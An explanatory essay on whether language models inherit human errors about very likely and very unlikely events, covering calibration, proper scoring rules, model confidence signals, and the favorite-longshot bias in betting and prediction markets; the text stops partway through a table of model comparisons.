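# Do AI models inherit human errors about very likely and very unlikely events?

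## Stated probabilities and what calibration means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing, which is full of guesses about what is likely to happen. If someone asks a model for the chance that a borrower defaults or a bill becomes law, it will write a number, called its *stated probability*. Psychologists and economists have found that people handle probabilities near 0% and 100% badly, and researchers can test whether the models repeat those errors.

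Suppose a model writes 5% for each of 1,000 unrelated events, and 20 of them happen. If 5% were right, about 50 should have happened, and the count would fall between roughly 36 and 64 about 95% of the time. So the true chance was probably near 2%, and the model overstated it by about three percentage points.

A three-point error matters more for unlikely events than for events near 50%. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance to each of 1,000 events whose true probability is 2%. Each event would cost a company $1 million, and a precaution that rules it out costs $30,000. At 5% the expected loss is $50,000, so the company buys the precaution, but it shouldn't, because the true expected loss is $20,000. Across all 1,000 events it spends $30 million to prevent $20 million of damage. If the events were even chances that the model put at 53%, the expected loss would be $530,000 by the model's estimate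 and $500,000 in truth, and the precaution would be worth buying either way. A precaution priced at $515,000 would be a mistake, but the company would lose only $15,000 by buying it. The two errors differ in ratio, since 5% is two and a half times 2%, while 53% is 1.06 times 50%. Underestimating by the same ratio does more harm. An insurer that prices policies on 1,000 such events at 2% when the truth is 5% collects $20 million and pays out $50 million.

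*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British formulas for estimating a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had checked on two million patients. The two rank patients about equally well, but one, NICE Framingham, gives risks that are too high. If doctors intervene at a stated risk of 20%, they would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using the accurate formula and 206 using NICE Framingham.

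### Calibration, log odds and the recalibration slope

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every number p, the events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. A forecaster who wrote 2% for all 1,000 events above would be perfectly calibrated even with no idea which 20 would happen. Telling the 20 from the 980 is a separate skill, which statisticians call *discrimination*.

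Percentages hide how far apart small probabilities are, so statisticians often convert them to *log odds*:

log odds of p = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An even chance has log odds of 0. A stated probability of 5% has log odds of −2.94 and a true probability of 2% has log odds of −3.89, a gap of 0.95. The gap between 50% and 53%, also three percentage points, is 0.12, about an eighth as large. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, and the steps from 1% to 0.1% and from 0.1% to 0.01% are roughly equal.

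With a record of forecasts and outcomes in hand, one can fit a straight line on this scale:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the stated probability

Clinical statisticians use the equation routinely. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives it in this form, with ideal values of 0 for a and 1 for b. The number b is the *recalibration slope*. **A slope above 1 means that the stated probabilities are too moderate, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.** *Compression* means that the probabilities are too moderate, or too close to 50%. Van Calster and colleagues cite an example of probabilities that were too extreme. Researchers built a formula for coronary artery disease on patients from 18 centers, and its slope was 0.63 when they tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

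The opening case alone does not determine the slope, because two different faults can turn a true 2% into a stated 5%, as the first two fault columns of this table show. The last column uses the Innsbruck slope, with *a* set to 0 for simplicity.

| Stated | True rate if too moderate (a = 0, b = 1.32) | True rate if too high throughout (a = −0.95, b = 1) | True rate if too extreme (a = 0, b = 0.63) |
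|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 95% | 98% | 88% | 86% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 97% | 95% |

A forecaster who compresses probabilities toward the middle and one who overestimates every probability will both give estimates that are too high for events with a 5% chance. For events with a 95% chance, the first forecaster's estimates will be too low, while the second's will still be too high. Any test for compression therefore needs likely events as well as unlikely ones.

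### Two scores that reward an honest number

The recalibration line describes a fault, but researchers need a score for each forecast to rank forecasters or train one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the usual requirement, which is that the scoring rule be proper. A rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the chance is q can't expect a better score by stating any other number. It is *strictly proper* if every other number gives a worse expected score.

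Two strictly proper rules dominate. Write p for the stated probability, and treat both scores as penalties, so that lower is better. The *Brier score* is the squared miss: (1 − p)² if the event happens, p² if it does not. The *log score* is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, prove both strictly proper by finding where the expected score peaks. With penalties the argument takes a line each, for an event whose true chance is q:

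The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q.

Under the log scoring rule, if an event has probability q and a forecaster states probability p, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), so the penalty falls as p rises to q and increases after that.

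The Brier and log scores are both proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, but they penalize errors differently. Writing 5% for a true 2% adds 0.0009 to the expected Brier penalty, the same as writing 53% for a true 50%. On the log score, the first error adds 0.012 and the second 0.0018, nearly seven times less. Serafini and colleagues point out that a flat 0% gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than double the true chance, so a forecaster who calls 2% events impossible beats one who puts them at 5%. On the log score, the forecaster who said 0% receives an infinite penalty the first time one of the events occurs. A good average Brier score is therefore weak evidence of calibration near 0% and 100%, but *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding that nobody should use it to calibrate forecasts of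 rare events, since the score is still proper.

### Three numbers that people call a model's probability

A human forecaster states a probability, which presumably reflects a belief. A language model also assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the literature often fails to distinguish these three quantities.

The stated probability is the one a model writes out as text, which is what a chatbot user sees. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) named it "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*.

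A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write, called the *next-token probability*. Laird, in a 2023 post on forecasting with language models, imagines asking a model for the chance that a human walks on Mars by 2030. The model's most likely reply might be "90%", and it might give that reply a probability of 80%. The 80% measures how likely the model is to write "90%", not how likely a human is to walk on Mars.

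If a question allows only "yes" or "no", the token probability of "yes" works as a forecast of the event. Token probabilities are less reliable as forecasts when answers are longer because, as Lin and colleagues observe, a claim that can be worded many ways may have a low probability in each wording. One remedy is to sample many answers and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Written confidence does better in some comparisons and token-based confidence does better in others. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which one does better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical.

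The *internal estimate* is the probability that best describes what the model's computation implies, whether or not the model states it. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they try to estimate it with *probes*, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) to predict, for example, whether an answer will be correct.

There is decent evidence that models have an internal confidence signal distinct from both their token probabilities and the confidence they state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer trivia questions and rate its own confidence. Six measures derived from token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activations just after the answer explained 38%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models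 use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) pushed the same model's activations toward or away from a pattern typical of confident answers. The share of questions it declined to answer fell from 66.5% with the strongest push away from confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward it, so the internal signal affects what the model does.

It is harder to establish whether that signal is *better* than the written number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model specially trained in forecasting. When the model wrote a confidence of 0.93 in its answer, the answer was right 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the written numbers. But the researchers had trained the probe on which answers came true, so it could learn a correction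 that nobody had applied to the written numbers. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the written numbers did, so its whole advantage was in the scale, and a simple rescaling of the written numbers might have gained much the same. The evidence is stronger for a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, because its probe was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which no rescaling could achieve.

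### How training could bend the written number

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because the log score is proper, one would expect the token probabilities to be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from tokens to the meanings of answers. If a model gave its top answers a probability of 70% and they were right 60% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would lower the penalty, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. The paper's experiments mostly support this for short answers from models that have only been pretrained.

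However, pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, including the probabilities people wrote in it. If people tend to write "5%" about things that happen 2% of the time, a model minimizes its penalty by predicting "5%". It would then learn the human error even if the scoring rule is proper. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) takes roughly the view that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right.

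That claim comes from a position paper, and an older experiment shows that it is incomplete. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labeled with how often GPT-3 got that type right. After this training, its written confidence matched its accuracy moderately well on other kinds of arithmetic. GPT-3 could not have achieved this by copying human phrases, because people find different sums hard. The experiment shows that a model can learn to report on its own accuracy, but not what it does without the extra training.

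*Post-training* comes next and turns the text predictor into an assistant. People rate its answers, or software checks them, and training reinforces the answers that score well. This can make calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less well after. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through training on mathematics problems with checked answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration got worse even though it became more accurate.

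Grading is part of the reason. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual tests to exams that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing never lowers the score. Right-or-wrong grading also ignores the size of a probability. For a yes-or-no event, forecasts of 2% and 40% both count as "no" and earn the same mark.

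Post-training can also make models more cautious. The GPT-4 report mentions models that hedge excessively after training on human ratings, and a model that had learned to avoid bold statements might write 5% when its internal estimate was 2%. But most measurements so far concern a model's confidence in its own answers, and forecasts of outside events may not shift in the same way.

### The question in three parts

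In betting markets, bets on unlikely outcomes cost too much and bets on likely ones too little, a pattern economists call the *favorite-longshot bias*. Someone who backs only 100-to-1 horses will, on average, lose a larger share of their money than someone who backs favorites.

Such prices are compressed when read as probabilities, as in the first fault column of the table. A model that had learned this bias should show a slope above 1, while one that had learned to overstate its confidence should show a slope below 1. If a model had learned both, the two errors might largely cancel and leave the slope close to 1.

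The question in the title therefore has three parts. The first is whether current models' probabilities are distorted at all, or whether events they put at 5% happen 5% of the time and events they put at 95% happen 95% of the time. The second is whether any distortion is in the model's internal estimate or only in the probability it reports. Economists have an older version of this problem, since a bettor may overpay for a long shot because he misjudges its chances or because he enjoys the gamble. The third is whether the distortion came from people. A slope above 1 would not prove that it did, because a cautious style from post-training affects the numbers in the same way as a habit copied from human text.

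## How people misprice and misstate very likely and very unlikely events

The human errors that a model could inherit show up in the prices people pay for bets and the probabilities they state.

### The racetrack

Horse racing has the longest record of how people price likely and unlikely events. American tracks put all the money bet on a race into one pool, keep a cut, and divide the rest among those who backed the winner. A horse's share of the pool therefore serves as the crowd's estimate of its chance of winning. If 10% of the money is on a horse, a winning $1 bet returns $10 before the cut, which is fair only if the horse wins one time in ten.

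In *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, Griffith (1949) tested these prices on 1,386 races from 1947. He grouped horses by their odds and multiplied the number of winners in each group by the payout per dollar bet, corrected for the track's cut. If the odds are right, the product equals the number of horses in the group, since 100 horses that pay $5 per dollar bet should include 20 winners. The odds were close to right on average, but favorites won somewhat more often than their odds implied and long shots less often. The errors changed direction at a probability of about 16%, compared with 18% when Griffith repeated the work on races from August 1934, during the Depression.

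That turning point is far below 50% because the average race had nine horses, so the average chance was 11%. The shares of a pool add up to 100%, so if bettors put too much on some horses, they must put too little on others. A horse with a 30% chance is a favorite in such a race, and bettors put too little on it. A forecaster who compressed every probability toward 50% would instead rate that horse's chance too high. Both errors give the recalibration line a slope above 1, but the racetrack's line also has an *a* above 0.

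Later data from the United States, Britain and Australia show the same pattern. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, estimate that American bettors lose about 61% of the money they stake at odds of 100-to-1 or longer, compared with 5.5% on favorites. They also cite two studies that found no bias in 5,343 races in Hong Kong, one of which also found none in 1,738 races in Japan. Schnytzer and Westreich (2011), in *Information and Attitudes to Risk at the Track*, report that at least one large Australian market has no bias or a reversed one, and object that the usual theories do not allow for such markets. If everyone misjudged small probabilities in the same way, and prices simply reflected that, Hong Kong should show the same bias as the United States. Busche and Hall (1988), in *An Exception to the Risk Preference Anomaly*, noticed that bettors in Hong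 Kong staked far more money per race than those in North America, which suggests that the bias might shrink in bigger markets.

### Polymarket and the problem of counting

Prediction markets let researchers test for these errors on a much wider range of events. Users trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 8 cents can be read as a probability of 8%. News reports often quote the prices as probabilities, which is one way the prices could get into a model's training text.

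The largest recent study covers Polymarket, a market that runs on a blockchain. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. For each purchase in a market that had settled, they calculated what the buyer would have earned by holding the contract to the end. Purchases below 10 cents count as long shots and those at 90 cents or more as favorites. They averaged the returns in three ways:

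| What gets equal weight | Return on long shots (95% interval) | Return on favorites (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% (−46.99 to +8.30) | +0.83% (+0.60 to +1.07) |
| Each contract | −6.30% (−8.38 to −4.22) | +0.277% (+0.242 to +0.312) |
| Each event | +4.09% (+1.29 to +6.90) | +0.392% (+0.345 to +0.440) |

Favorites make a little money in every row, but long shots range from a large loss to a gain because one event can hold many contracts. The 2024 presidential election, for example, had a separate contract for each candidate. Suppose one event has nine contracts whose long shots lose 20%, and another has one contract whose long shots gain 30%. The average is a loss of 15% over the ten contracts but a gain of 5% over the two events. On Polymarket, events with many contracts tended to have worse long-shot returns, so weighting every event equally raised the average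 by about ten percentage points. Weighting events by dollars lowered it by 23 points, because bettors spent more on long shots in the events where long shots did badly. The dollar-weighted average is the least certain of the three, and its interval includes zero.

None of the three rows is the "real" bias. Returns are also a poor guide to how wrong the probabilities were, because a return divides the error by the price. The average long shot cost 1.17 cents and paid out about 0.94% of the time, so an error of 0.23 percentage points produced the 19% loss. With each contract weighted equally, long shots paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, yet lost 6.3% on average. For example, a 1-cent contract with a true chance of 0.5% would lose 50% on average, and an 8-cent contract with a true chance of 9.5% would gain 19%. The average return would be a loss of about 16%,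 although the two prices are on average half a percentage point too low.

Measured in percentage points, the biggest errors were in the middle of the scale. Contracts priced at around 35 cents paid out 5.9 points less often than their prices implied, and those at around 60 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count this as evidence against the idea that people mainly misjudge very small and very large probabilities. In log odds, though, the error at 35 cents (about 0.27) is not much larger than the error on the average long shot (about 0.22). This comparison is rough because the two figures weight the trades differently.

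The bias also depends on the subject. In crypto and politics, long shots lost money and favorites made money, whether the researchers weighted returns by contract or by dollar. Political long shots lost 16% by contract and 46% by dollar. The bias was absent in sports, where economists first found it. Long shots in sports had positive average returns, though the intervals included zero, and favorites had no consistent gain. Sports made up more than half of the settled contracts.

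### Kalshi and the weather

Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange, shows a stronger bias. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected prices for 46,282 contracts up to April 2025. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less per contract lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents earned a small profit. As they point out, someone who buys 5-cent contracts that win 3% of the time loses 40%, so the errors in probability were again only a few points. Traders who accepted someone else's offer lost 31% on average and those who posted offers lost 10%, and cheap contracts did worse in both groups. The bias was weaker in the 2025 data. Kalshi's losses aren't directly comparable with Polymarket's, because Bürgi and colleagues used one price per contract per day and subtracted fees.

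The bias was present even in the most heavily traded contracts on both exchanges. On Kalshi, it appeared at every level of trading volume. On Polymarket, long shots lost the most, 29%, in the contracts with the heaviest previous trading.

In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) found across 41.6 million Kalshi trades that traders also bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". This differs from the favorite-longshot bias, which makes a cheap "no" as overpriced as a cheap "yes". Betting too much on "yes" produces the "too high throughout" fault from the table in the previous section.

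Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted the recalibration line to trades on both exchanges, separately by subject and by time left before the market closed. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | 3–6 hours left | 12–24 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
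| Weather | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

With a slope of 1.83, and *a* at zero, a political contract at 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Political prices on Polymarket were also compressed, with an average slope of 1.45. The individual numbers are uncertain, since Le estimates that about half of the variation among the finer-grained slopes behind the analysis is noise.

Le used only prices from 5 to 95 cents, so the slopes are weak evidence about the ends of the scale. That may help explain why Le's results conflict with those of Bürgi and colleagues, who found no clear tendency for profits to rise with price in Kalshi's political contracts. About two-thirds of their prices were near the ends, and they counted each price once. Le gave large trades more weight, and in Kalshi's political markets the large trades had the most compressed prices.

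Weather prices err in the other direction shortly before the outcome. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the peak, contracts priced at 75 to 95 cents won about 10 points less often than their prices implied. If an 85-cent contract wins 75% of the time, the slope is about 0.63, as extreme as the slope for the heart-disease formula tested in Innsbruck. Long shots were also overpriced 48 hours ahead, but only by about 0.9 points. Le suggests that traders overreact to the latest forecast, though neither study tests this.

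### What people say about rare events

A market price can differ from what any trader believes, and most of what people write about probability doesn't involve a bet. The classic study of judgments made without betting is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In one experiment, people who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. For scale, the researchers told one group that car accidents kill 50,000 a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. The researchers also counted how often each cause of death appeared in a local daily newspaper.

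| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, car-accident group | Estimate, electrocution group | Newspaper count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 | 36 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 | 49 |

Both groups greatly overestimated rare causes and greatly underestimated common ones. The group that heard the larger reference number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

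This looks like the racetrack pattern, but the turning point is at a much lower probability. In the car-accident group it was about 800 deaths a year in a population of 205 million, or 1 in 256,000. Heart disease killed about 0.36% of the population each year, but people in this study put the figure at about 0.013%. At a racetrack, bettors would be expected to overprice a horse with a 0.36% chance of winning. People therefore don't always overestimate small probabilities. In both cases they seem to pull their numbers toward the middle of whatever range they are considering, and 0.36% can be at the top of one range and the bottom of another.

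The 1978 study also concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones. Its participants thought homicide killed about four times as many people as diabetes, when it killed half as many. Pachur's *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds* challenges this conclusion. Whether the bias is in the media or in people's minds matters less for language models than for psychologists, because models learn from what people publish. In the newspaper count, homicide came up nearly six times as often as heart disease, which killed 39 times as many people. A model could learn a distorted picture from such coverage even if newspaper readers did not.

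### Experts who are too sure

Experts tend to state probabilities that are too extreme. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries, and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. Such overconfidence means that near-certain claims fail too often. If an official's 95% claims come true 80% of the time, and the 5% claims 20% of the time, the slope of observed against stated log-odds is 0.47. Two minutes of training on patterns of overconfidence substantially improved the officials' judgments.

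The officials also tended to believe false statements. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes how Friedman tested for this. In some surveys, half of the participants estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the rest estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. Leaving ties aside, the two average answers should add up to 100%. The total will be higher if people tend to accept whichever statement they are shown. Kalshi traders err in the same direction when they favor "yes".

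Individuals can be overconfident even when prices are too moderate, because a price combines many opinions. If one official says 95% and another says 5%, both may be far too sure, but their average is 50%. Some human forecasts avoid both errors; for example, Le cites research on forecasting tournaments in which well-organized teams were well calibrated. A language model learns from all of these sources, so it might imitate a single confident expert or something closer to the average of a crowd.

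Human text therefore contains more than one distortion that a model could inherit, and anyone who claims that a model has inherited one needs to say which. A model that copied political betting prices would have a slope above 1, while one that copied the officials would have a slope below 1. If a model had learned to lean toward "yes", its probabilities for a statement and its opposite would add up to more than 100%.

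## Taste for risk or misjudged chances: how betting economists tell them apart

Long shots can be overpriced because bettors overestimate their chances, or because bettors know the chances and enjoy the gamble. The reason matters for a language model that learns from prices. If bettors overestimate the chances, the prices reflect a human error about probability, and a model that repeats them inherits that error. If bettors only enjoy the gamble, a model that treats a 5-cent price for a $1 payout as a 5% chance introduces an error that the bettors didn't make.

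### Two curves that fit the same prices

A winning $1 bet on a horse at 99/1 odds pays $99 in profit and returns the dollar staked. If such horses win one race in 200, a $1 bet returns 50 cents on average, ignoring the track's cut. Economists have to explain why anyone makes that bet.

One answer is *risk-love*. Bettors know that the chance p is 1 in 200, but large wins are worth more to them than their size in dollars suggests. Write U(O) for the value of winning at odds O, on a scale where losing the bet is worth 0 and not betting is worth 1. Bettors keep betting until a further bet is worth exactly as much as staying out:

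p × U(O) = 1

Someone who valued money in proportion to its amount would have U(99) = 100, but U(99) has to be 200 to explain this horse's price.

The other answer is *misperception*. Bettors value money in proportion to its amount, but they act as if the chance were π(p) instead of p:

π(p) × (O + 1) = 1

The same price now requires π(0.5%) = 1%, so bettors treat the horse as twice as likely to win as it is.

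The average return at each set of odds gives one point on a utility curve, U, and one on a probability-weighting curve, π. An economist can therefore always draw a U that explains the average returns and a π that explains them equally well, and more data of this kind only makes both curves more precise. Snowberg and Wolfers had records of all 6.4 million starts in American races from 1992 to 2001, but average returns on bets to win cannot show whether a taste for risk or misjudged chances caused the bias.

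The idea behind π comes from *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In that theory people apply a *probability weighting function*, which usually gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Drazen Prelec proposed a version in 1998 with one adjustable number, β:

π(p) = exp( −(−ln p)^β )

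When β is 1, the weight equals the true probability. Snowberg and Wolfers found that a β of 0.928 fits the American odds closely. Green, Lee and Rothschild (2018), in *The Favorite-Longshot Midas*, repeated the exercise on 30,631 American races from 2016 to 2018 and got 0.900. The two values give these weights:

| True chance | Weight if β = 0.928 | Weight if β = 0.900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
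| 1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 49.1% | 48.7% |
| 90% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| 99% | 98.6% | 98.4% |

These distortions are small. If the weights in the middle column were stated as probabilities, the 1% and 99% rows would give a recalibration slope of about 1.1, compared with the 1.83 that Le found for some political prices on Kalshi. But a bettor who pays 1.6 cents for a 1% chance of a dollar loses 38% of the money on average.

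The risk-loving curve implies stranger behavior. Green and colleagues estimate that a risk-loving bettor would give up $100 for an even chance of $123, a gamble worth $61.50 on average. They also found that neither curve explains why bettors lose about 15 cents per dollar on favorites at 1/1. Prelec's curve crosses the true probability at about 37% whatever the value of β, so people who followed it would undervalue any horse with a better chance than that. They would back such a horse only if the bet made money on average. Risk-lovers would accept a small average loss to gamble on a likely winner, but not one as large as 15%.

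### Bets on more than one horse

Snowberg and Wolfers separated the two models with compound bets. An *exacta* pays if the bettor names the first two horses in order, a *quinella* if the bettor names the first two in either order, and a *trifecta* if the bettor names the first three in order. Bets to win have already fixed both curves, so each model predicts the prices of these bets with nothing left to adjust. For an exacta on horse A to win and horse B to come second, at odds E, the predictions are:

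misperception: π(pA) × π(pB|A) × (E + 1) = 1

risk-love: pA × pB|A × U(E) = 1

Here pB|A is the chance that B comes second if A wins. Bettors who misperceive chances distort the chance at each step and then multiply the distorted values. Risk-lovers multiply the true chances and care only about the size of the final payout.

Suppose horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1, again ignoring the track's cut. Under misperception, bettors act as if A's chance of winning is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 and B's is 0.1. If A wins, the remaining horses share a perceived chance of 0.8, so B's perceived chance of coming second is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The exacta with A first and B second then has a perceived chance of 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025, or 1 in 40, so its odds are 39/1. The reverse order has a perceived chance of 0.1 × 0.2/0.9 = 0.022, or 1 in 45, so its odds are 44/1. The quinella covers both orders, so its perceived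 chance is 0.047 and its odds are about 20/1. All three match the average odds in the data.

Risk-lovers would produce different odds. Snowberg and Wolfers calculate that a risk-loving bettor accepts odds of 39/1 on a bet that wins only one time in 54, because the large payout makes up for the poor chance. The exacta at 39/1 wins about one time in 40, so it is a much better bet. Risk-lovers would keep buying it until its odds shortened. Putting a 1-in-40 chance into the simple risk-loving curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted gives odds of roughly 30/1.

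Across all the compound bets in the data, misperception came closer to the actual price more often than risk-love did:

| Bet | Number of bets | Misperception closer | Average error, misperception | Average error, risk-love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 57.9% | 28.0% | 34.3% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 54.0% | 36.3% | 39.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 71.1% | 57.4% | 100% |

The errors are percentages of the actual price, and they are large even for the better model, misperception. Its lead on quinellas is also small and depends partly on the formula for second place. That formula can fail because a strong favorite that loses may have gone lame during the race, and then it probably won't come second either. When Snowberg and Wolfers used the actual frequency of second places instead, the misperception model was closer to the actual price for 57.1% of exactas, 69.6% of trifectas and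 only 51.3% of quinellas.

They then ran a stricter test, estimating how likely A was to beat B given that the two took the first two places. In the example, a risk-lover reads the 39/1 exacta as a chance of 0.018 and the 20/1 quinella as about 0.046. Dividing the first by the second gives A a 40% chance of having beaten B, although A is the favorite of the two and actually beats B about 60% of the time. When B wins instead, the records contain only the payout on that finishing order, 44/1. The same calculation then gives B a 35% chance and A a 65% chance. The risk-love model therefore gives A a lower chance in the races A wins than in the races it loses. Over 60,288 races, its predictions were negatively related to the results, while the misperception model's were positively related.

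Researchers can put a similar question to a language model by comparing its probability for a compound event with its probabilities for the parts.

### What the compound bets leave open

The test supports only the kind of misperception in which bettors misjudge each step of an exacta separately. Bettors who instead think of "A first, B second" as a single event and misjudge its combined chance would treat an exacta exactly as they would treat a horse with the same chance of winning, so their prices would be the same as a risk-lover's. Suppose β is 0.928, A has a 20% chance of winning, and B then has a 12.5% chance of coming second. A bettor who distorts each step acts on 21.1% × 13.9% = 2.9%, while one who distorts the combined chance of 2.5% acts on 3.5%. The results are as much evidence against this second kind of bettor as against the risk-lover. Snowberg and Wolfers point out that people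 in laboratory experiments also tend to take such gambles one step at a time.

For some distortions, the two methods give the same answer, so compound bets can't show which one people use. If bettors raise every probability to the same power, distorting before or after multiplying makes no difference, because (xy)^α = x^α × y^α. Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023) prove a related result in *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* about learning that some outcomes are impossible. Distorting before or after the news leads to the same beliefs only if the distortion raises each probability to a common power, multiplies it by a fixed weight for that outcome, and rescales the total to 100%. Prelec's curve has this form only when β is 1, so for other values of β, compound bets can show which method people use.

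π may not describe beliefs at all. In prospect theory, the weight on an outcome is how much it counts in a decision. Someone can know that a horse has a 1% chance of winning and still weight a win as if the chance were 1.6%. In that case, π would describe a taste for certain kinds of gamble. Snowberg and Wolfers accept this reading in a note, and say in their conclusion that neither of their labels is particularly accurate. Their test rules out a taste that depends only on the size of the payout, but it can't show that anyone holds a false belief. Asking bettors what they think a horse's chances are would test this more directly, but betting records don't contain that information.

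### Evidence from single bets

Two earlier attempts to separate taste for risk from misperception used only bets to win. They relied on differences between races, because average returns can't distinguish the two explanations. The researcher starts with a candidate utility function U or probability weighting function π. In any one race, bettors must find every horse equally attractive at the final odds, and the chances must add up to 100%, so the odds and the candidate function together imply a win probability for each horse. The researcher then keeps the function that best predicts the winners. Snowberg and Wolfers report that Bruno Jullien and Bernard Salanié's 2000 study favored misperception and that a 2007 manuscript by Amit Gandhi favored taste for risk.

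Jullien and Salanié (2005), in *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors*, applied the method to 34,443 British races from 1986 to 1995. When they fitted a weighting function to the chance of winning, it was almost a straight line, so bettors hardly overrated long shots. They found a marked distortion only when they fitted a separate curve to the chance of losing. Bettors put too much weight on losing, and the excess was larger for a horse that loses 60% of the time than for one that loses 99% of the time. On this evidence, favorites are better value because bettors exaggerate the risk of losing on them. Charpin also found probability weighting for losses but not for gains in French races from 2013 to 2015.

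Even this does not establish an error. Jullien and Salanié show that prices would be identical if bettors weighed chances correctly but got more pleasure from betting on less likely winners. They conclude that the data cannot distinguish this explanation from bettors weighing chances incorrectly.

Gandhi and Salanié later worked on the question together. Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, used 26,525 American races and let the curves take almost any shape. They scored each model by how well it predicted winners, with a penalty for every adjustable number. These are the improvements over a model in which bettors neither love risk nor distort chances:

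| What the model allows to be nonlinear | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Weight on probabilities only | 29.7 |
| Value of money only | 49.9 |
| Both, as separate curves | 61.2 |
| Both, in any combination | 73.1 |

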